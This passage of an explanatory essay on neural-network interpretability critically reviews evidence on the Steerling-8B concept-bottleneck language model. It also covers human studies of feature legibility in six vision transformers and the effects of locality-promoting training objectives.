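Yan and colleagues had to examine their sparse units after training to find out what the units represented. Developers can instead choose the concepts first and train particular parts of a network to represent them. Unlike unsupervised penalties, the labels specify which properties the network should separate.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) proposed networks that predict named concepts from the input, then predict the answer from those concepts. A network that identifies birds might first estimate the colour of the head and the shape of the beak. If it gets the beak shape wrong, a person can correct it and the network recalculates its answer.

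Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found cases where correcting a single concept also corrected the model's answer. But corrections helped some models much less than others, even when they had been about equally accurate beforehand. So a unit can predict its concept well without being a good way to control the model's answer.

### What a label can leave out

Concept units can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem called leakage. Suppose a unit labelled "sports" has an activation of 0.9 for articles about women's sport and 0.8 for articles about men's. Both values correctly indicate sport, but the rest of the network can use the difference to distinguish women's sport from men's. Someone who switched the unit off would unknowingly remove information about gender too.

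The risk depends partly on how the network is trained. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) compares two methods. In joint training, both halves of the network learn together, so the loss on the final answer can push extra information into the concept units. In independent training, the second half learns from the true concept values, which contain none of this extra information. But when people use the model, the second half receives the first half's imperfect estimates instead.

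### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, applied the idea to Steerling, a language model with eight billion weights. The company announced the model in February (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026), and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how it was built. Nearly all the evidence about Steerling comes from Guide Labs, which is evaluating its own product.

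No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues made one:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model, Mistral Small, tagged each passage with its topics, purpose and tone, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters. The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had Mistral Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left over 33,000 concepts.
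3. They trained a smaller network to recognise these concepts and used it to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

The labels are imprecise. Mistral Small rated how relevant the smaller network's labels were to new passages, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.94, just below "moderately present", compared with 3.50 for the concepts derived directly from the original tags.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the concepts made sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only a list of words that were unusually common in passages labelled with that concept. They named the list and rated how clearly it formed a single concept. They judged 55% of the lists recognisable, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent.

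Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of these concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Mistral Small's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, names written by other annotators scored 3.50, and names of related but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the automatic names usually fit the labelled text. But the annotators never saw Steerling's internals, so the study doesn't show that its units match their names.

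### Adding up one score

Like other transformers, Steerling turns the text into a vector h for each token. An ordinary model multiplies h by a separate vector W_y for each possible output token y to get the scores that go into the softmax. Steerling has a module between the transformer and this last step that splits h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here Kᵢ is the learned vector for known concept i, and kᵢ is its activation, between 0 and 1. Uⱼ and uⱼ are the corresponding vector and activation for unsupervised concept j, one of about 101,000 whose meanings emerge in training without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Multiplying each part by W_y gives the amount it adds to the score for y.

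Suppose the text is "The judge sentenced him to five years in", and the token in question is "prison". All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Part | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: criminal law | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Known: formal tone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Known: cooking | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Unsupervised concept | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Residual | | | 0.6 |
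| Total score | | | 5.5 |

A reader can predict that removing "criminal law" from this sum will lower the score from 5.5 to 1.9. Legibility, as defined here, requires that people can make this kind of prediction.

However, an exact sum is easy to get. Anyone could take an ordinary model, name some random vectors, subtract them from h and call the rest a residual, and the vectors and residual would add up to h exactly. How useful such a sum is depends on whether the concepts match their names and how much is left in the residual.

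The sum also begins at h, after 32 transformer layers. It shows that "criminal law" raised the score for "prison", but not how the transformer identified the subject or whether it used that concept in those layers. Guide Labs' software can estimate which words in the prompt influenced the output, but that doesn't explain the computation either. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the entire model understandable.

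A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* raises a related worry, that training on labelled concepts could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The concepts do affect the scores, because the scores are calculated from them. But the layers below could still arrive at "prison" in some other way and then activate concepts that fit.

### Keeping the three parts apart

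Steerling is a diffusion language model that learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Three other losses shape the concept module.

The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. Because a label applies to a whole passage, the program first calculates the probability that at least one token expresses the concept:

1 − Π(1 − kₜ)

where kₜ is the concept's activation at token t, and Π multiplies over the hidden tokens in the passage. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. The loss then pushes this number towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

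The reconstruction loss trains the unsupervised concepts to reproduce what remains of h after the correct known concepts are subtracted, which leaves less for the residual. The independence loss penalises correlations between the known and unsupervised parts. The program also switches off the residual at random so the model can't depend on it too much.

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones before the last step, every time at first and about half the time later in the main training run. In a test with a smaller model, phasing the labels out completely had little effect on capability but made the concepts match their names much less closely. Mistral Small rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that concept promoted most, and the average stalled near 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching about 3.7. This is some of the clearest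 evidence that the training method affects legibility.

Steerling eventually had to work without labels, so a shorter second stage of training phased them out. The match between names and tokens stayed about the same, at 3.73 before this stage and 3.77 after it.

These losses still might not catch a "sports" unit that also carried gender. The unit would detect sport correctly, so its concept loss would be low. The independence loss changes only the unsupervised concepts, so it would tend to remove gender from them because the known part already contained it. The independence loss could therefore be low even though the sports unit leaked gender.

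Removing the residual would force all information through the concepts, but it may also reduce performance. When Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had reported only a small loss in performance for an earlier design without a residual. Guide Labs found that removing the residual from the finished Steerling had little effect on several benchmarks. The residual may matter more during training than afterwards.

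### A fixed cost or a growing one?

Madsen and colleagues studied how much the concept module worsens performance by comparing ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. For each of these four families, they trained models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets and fitted curves to the results. They conclude that the module causes a small, fixed offset instead of a penalty that grows with scale.

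The table shows how quickly the loss fell in these fits. The loss floor is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data.

| Models | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Loss floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15.3% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

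Taken literally, these numbers mean the module makes models improve faster and lowers the best loss they could reach. It is hard to see why an added constraint would do that. Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement to the fixed size of the concept library. The module accounts for about 89% of the weights in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling, so the smallest models do unusually badly and the curve looks steeper. This explanation is plausible, and there is no sign of a growing penalty. But a curve distorted in this way can't establish that the penalty is constant, and the wide intervals for the loss floor leave its size at large scale uncertain.

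The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. Their listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for models without the module, a factor of 17, and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ for models with it, a factor of 31. Training Steerling took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest of these budgets, and Steerling has no matching model without the module.

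The small models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well. The curve fitted to them gave 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, so Steerling gave the right token about 10% less probability than predicted. A simpler fit without a loss floor gave 2.25. Predicting loss from small models makes it easier to plan a larger model of this kind, but it doesn't show how much better Steerling would have been without concepts. Still, nothing in these results suggests that concepts require anything like the hundredfold or greater increase in compute that sparse weights do.

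### Four measures of legibility

Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models become more interpretable. Four measures improved with compute in both families, and the researchers used the small diffusion models to predict Steerling's results:

| Measure | Better if | Predicted | Steerling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
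| Share of scores from concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between names and tokens (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

Two of these measures are losses that the models were trained to reduce, so some improvement with more training is expected. The concept loss is also low partly because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. If a passage has about eight of 33,732 labels, a model that gave every label the same small probability, regardless of the text, would score about 0.0022. Guide Labs reports that Steerling ranked text with a concept above text without it 96.2% of the time, which is better evidence that the units detect their concepts.

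Steerling's independence loss was better than the table predicted, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second fit that treated model size and amount of data separately.

The share of scores from concepts counts known and unsupervised concepts together. In the invented example, it is 4.9 out of 5.5, or 89%, while the known concepts alone account for 67%. The share would still be 89% if nearly all of the 4.9 came from unsupervised concepts. People have to work out what the unsupervised concepts mean after training, as with any other network. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives some readable examples, including concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages.

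The match between names and tokens is the most informative of the four, because no loss in the main training run rewarded it directly. But the ratings came from Mistral Small, which had also tagged the text and named the concepts, so its errors in one step could carry over to the next.

In their earlier study, Ismail and colleagues found that concept detection stayed about the same across three model sizes, while independence improved. Together, the results are better evidence that these forms of legibility persist as models grow than that they reliably increase.

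### Steerling and its peers

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues compare it with six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. These averaged 57.8%, which puts Steerling about 11% behind, but the range is wide:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
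| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

Steerling leads LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Without that test, both older models would be slightly ahead. Steerling's GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% in the second training stage, which included more mathematical text.

The gap also grew after the models were trained to follow instructions. The tuned version of Steerling averaged 33.6% on six tests, while five similarly tuned models averaged 45.4%.

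None of this isolates the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in their data, compute and design. Steerling also had problems unrelated to the concepts. In the later part of the main run, the training program hid too many tokens at once, and scores on knowledge and reasoning tests fell. Comparing Steerling with an 8B diffusion model trained the same way but without the module would show the effect much more clearly, but Steerling's main run alone took about 161,000 GPU-hours.

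### Turning concepts up and down

If a concept has a name and a vector, people should be able to use it to control the model. Madsen and colleagues tested this by adding a concept's vector to the transformer's hidden layers while Steerling generated text. They used Mistral Small to rate the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well written it was. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so it is low if either average is low.

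| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after the main run | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after the main run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main run, about a third of the concepts didn't activate at any steering strength. In the second stage, Madsen and colleagues therefore trained Steerling with added concept vectors and rewarded it for activating the right unit and producing words typical of the concept. This helped, but the combined score was still no better than when the earlier version was given a description of the concept. Having a vector for each concept was evidently not enough to make steering work well.

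In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested whether Steerling could recognise from patient descriptions which cases needed urgent attention. Among 200 cases written by a doctor, it caught 47 hazards and missed 85. The researchers then changed the activations of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. The best of five fixed settings corrected 17 of the missed cases but introduced errors in 25 that Steerling had got right. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and introduced errors in 29, so choosing apparently relevant concepts gave no advantage.

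Steerling uses only the 32 strongest of its 33,732 known concepts for each token, so nearly all of them should be inactive. Basu and colleagues think the concepts had little influence because 99.92% of their activations were close to zero, but this sparsity doesn't show that the active concepts are unimportant.

Steerling could also barely tell hazards from harmless cases to begin with. Across all 400 cases in the study, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. Changing a few concepts can't bring out a judgement the model is unable to make. The scoring also relied on keywords, and a better version of it raised another model's detection rate from 45% to 73%. The result is therefore weak evidence against labelled concepts in general, but it shows that a relevant name didn't make a concept a useful control in this case.

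Other researchers can run more tests of this kind because the model is public. They will find it harder to measure the drawbacks of the concepts, since Guide Labs did not release the training code.

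## Six vision models judged by people

Steerling's annotators never saw its internals, but Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed people features from inside six vision models and tested how well they understood them. All six are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process the patches much as a language model processes tokens. They differ in what they learned from:

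- ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised models, which learned to name the category of a labelled picture.
- CLIP and SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions.
- DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised, meaning that they learned from pictures alone.

The last four are about the same size as ViT-B.

### Right answers without understanding

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) was the largest earlier comparison, with over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then picked which of two new pictures activated it strongly. Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. No model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, so neither larger models nor more data seemed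 to help.

Participants can do well on this task by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the pictures that barely activate a unit show corn, and one of the new pictures shows corn, the other is probably right. Colin and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the nine strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy was still 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

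In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting the new baselines to correct for guessing leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses the ranking. But the models tie if the correction instead divides each gain by the points available above the baseline. ResNet-50 gained 23 of 40 points and the transformer 26.4 of 46.4, both about 57%. The control experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt the published ranking, but only weak evidence for the reverse.

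### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by not offering any wrong answers to eliminate. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's final patch activations for 1.28 million ImageNet images. Each autoencoder described a patch using 38 of its 7,680 features (38 of 3,840 for ViT-S).

To choose comparable features, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model and ran all the models on the same 559 pictures, each from a different broad category. For each picture, they took the three features that mattered most to the classifier's answer. This produced between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

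Participants saw a computer-generated image that strongly activated a feature, nine real pictures that did the same, and heatmaps of where the feature was active in them. They then did one of two tasks:

- **Locating.** They clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture.
- **Describing.** They wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

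Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people online and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their quality checks.

They scored each click using a heatmap of the new picture. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the one clicked, and m the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

0.5 · p/m if p is less than m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

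A click on a pixel of average activation therefore scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. A click on a pixel with higher activation than 90% of the others scores 0.75 if the feature is active only in a small area (m = 0.8) and 0.9 if its activation is spread out (m = 0.5).

Random clicking averages 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.35 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, rather than 0.5 for every feature. The correction is therefore imperfect, and it penalizes concentrated features more.

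Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility, measured with a version of CLIP, is how well a description matches the relevant parts of the nine pictures, and its chance level is 0.19. Agreement, measured with a language model, is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

### The older kind of model wins

The table shows each model's median scores, with locating on a scale from 0 to 100, and its average confidence rating:

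| Model | Locating | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beat the four newer models of its size on all three measures of understanding. It also had higher plausibility than any of them when Colin and colleagues replaced CLIP with six other scoring models. Its lead in locating features is less certain. With a different method of making heatmaps, its lead over DINOv3 fell from 6.4 points to 1.4 on the same clicks, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

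People were most confident about DINOv2, although it ranked last on locating and agreement. A model can therefore seem more legible than it is. This is a problem for tests that measure only whether a feature seems meaningful, such as the one in which ten people judged codes from CLIP with resets.

The design may favour the supervised models, because they were trained to name categories and Colin and colleagues chose the features that mattered most for that task. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compared a supervised ViT with DINOv2 on 12 broad categories, such as birds and furniture. For nine of them, the best single number in the supervised model's activations indicated the category better than the best one in DINOv2's. A test based on textures or distances might rank the models differently.

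The autoencoders also captured different shares of the variation in each model's activations, such as 72% for ViT-B and 90% for SigLIP. In the published figures for the six models, this share has a rank correlation of −0.77 with the locating score and −0.94 with plausibility. Perhaps the supervised models look more legible partly because their autoencoders left out more of what is hard to read. Colin and colleagues reject reconstruction quality as an explanation because ViT-S and ViT-B have nearly the same share but differ by almost six points on locating. That difference shows that something else matters too, but it doesn't rule out an effect of reconstruction quality.

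Replacing people with automatic scores would make such comparisons cheaper, but different scores can rank the models differently. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, applied several such scores to autoencoder features from a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP. With one type of autoencoder and pictures from 100 ImageNet categories, a score based on the similarity of the pictures that activate a feature ranked the supervised model first and SigLIP last. A score based on how well a language model could describe a feature and then predict its activations reversed that order. With another type of autoencoder, the second score ranked DINOv2 first. Colin and colleagues used only one type of autoencoder, so their ranking might also depend on that choice.

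The tests cover only part of what legibility means here. Participants were asked to predict where a feature would be active, but not how switching it off would affect the model's answer.

### Small spots and broad categories

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that went along with these scores. One was locality, the degree to which a feature's activation is concentrated in a few pixels. For a heatmap x with n pixels, they measured it as

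(√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the result is 1 if all the activation is in one pixel, 0.59 if two pixels share it equally, and 0 if all four do. It doesn't matter whether the two pixels are next to each other.

They also compared the models with people's judgements of similarity. Some of these were coarse, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The table shows the correlations across the six models:

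| Property | Locating | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Dividing a picture into labelled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling which patches belong to the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity judgements | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

None of the correlations with performance is statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. Six models are too few to support that conclusion, because a rank correlation across six items without ties has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level in an exact test. A real trade-off could easily go undetected, and the second row looks more like a trade-off than independence.

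The same shortage of models makes the positive results uncertain. Colin and colleagues report 33 such correlations, and one or two would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance. Coarse similarity had weaker, non-significant correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 on a second dataset. Fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, did not correlate significantly with any of the scores.

Locality has better support, because all three correlations are high and there is a plausible reason for them. A concentrated heatmap points to an object part or a texture, while people shown a diffuse one have to guess what the active regions have in common. The way clicks were scored doesn't explain the result, since the scoring is stricter for concentrated features. But another measure that also reflects whether the active pixels are close together was significantly correlated only with agreement.

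### Does a local objective help?

Colin and colleagues suggest training models with objectives that promote local features. They say DINOv3, their main example, has such an objective, and it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on locating. But CLIP did just as well as DINOv3 without one, and ViT-B, trained only with labels, did better than both.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 both use a patch-level loss called iBOT. The network sees a picture with some patches hidden and has to predict what a teacher network, which sees the whole picture, outputs for them. During long training runs, unrelated patches still become too similar. The paper *DINOv3* (2025) therefore adds Gram anchoring, which penalises

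‖XXᵀ − GGᵀ‖²

Each row of X is the current network's vector for one patch, scaled to length 1, and G holds the vectors from an earlier version of the network. XXᵀ contains the similarity of every pair of patches, so the penalty keeps these similarities close to their earlier values but lets the vectors themselves change.

The DINOv3 team used this penalty, called Gram anchoring, on a model with 6.7 billion weights. They then distilled that model into smaller ones without the penalty, including the size that Colin and colleagues tested. The tested model could therefore have benefited from the penalty only through its teacher. That teacher was also six times the size of the largest DINOv2 model and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

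Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, made a much cleaner comparison by training the same models on the same pictures with and without the iBOT loss. To test locality, they cut out a tenth of a picture, enlarged it, and matched each patch of the enlarged piece to the most similar patch in the full picture. A match was correct if it fell inside the cut-out area.

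The patch-level loss, iBOT, lowered accuracy by 11.8 points for ViT-S and 16.9 for ViT-B, but raised it by 3.3 and 4.0 points for the two larger sizes. Gram anchoring raised ViT-B's accuracy from 24.8% to 30.1%. When the earlier network used as the anchor had been trained without iBOT, ViT-B reached 40.8%, close to its accuracy without iBOT. That version of Gram anchoring lowered accuracy for ViT-L, the next larger size.

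An objective that operates on patches can therefore make patches harder to tell apart, and the effect can reverse with model size. Weng and colleagues' results show that describing a loss as one that "promotes local features" doesn't reliably predict its effect. They didn't measure how concentrated individual features were or ask people to interpret them.

### Changing only the training

*A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) points out that even in published comparisons of training objectives, the models often also differ in size, amount of data, resolution and number of training steps.

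Zimmermann and colleagues' study includes one comparison between two versions of ResNet-50, one of which was trained to resist small image changes designed to fool it. People understood the resistant network's units significantly better than the other's when the examples were computer-generated images. However, resistant networks may produce clearer generated images, so the improvement could come from the examples rather than the units. Real pictures helped people more than generated ones for both networks.

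In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) retrained networks with only one setting changed. They automatically scored how clear a neuron's theme is and how many unrelated things it responds to. In separate tests with 218 participants, these scores had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements.

An L1 penalty on activations made neurons clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant, a more encouraging result than the failed attempt with chess models. Dropout, which was expected to make neurons less readable, made them clearer in VGG-13, although more of them duplicated each other. It had little effect on two ResNets.

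In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) tried sparsity at a larger scale, with 2.2 billion captioned pictures. They made CLIP's final layer 72 times wider and added a ReLU, which left only 0.66% of its values active on average. The sparse model's accuracy on ImageNet was 77.1%, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data, but its average over six such tests was slightly higher, at 75.6% compared with 75.1%. It was less accurate at finding the right caption for a picture, at 59.9% compared with 62.7%.

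Its features scored 0.549 on a clarity measure similar to Dreyer and colleagues' measure, while two sparse autoencoders trained on existing CLIP models scored about 0.52 and random pictures scored 0.485. This suggests that sparsity during training can work at least as well as decoding a model after training. But Qin and colleagues did not ask people to judge the features, and confident impressions of DINOv2 show why plausible-looking pictures are not enough.
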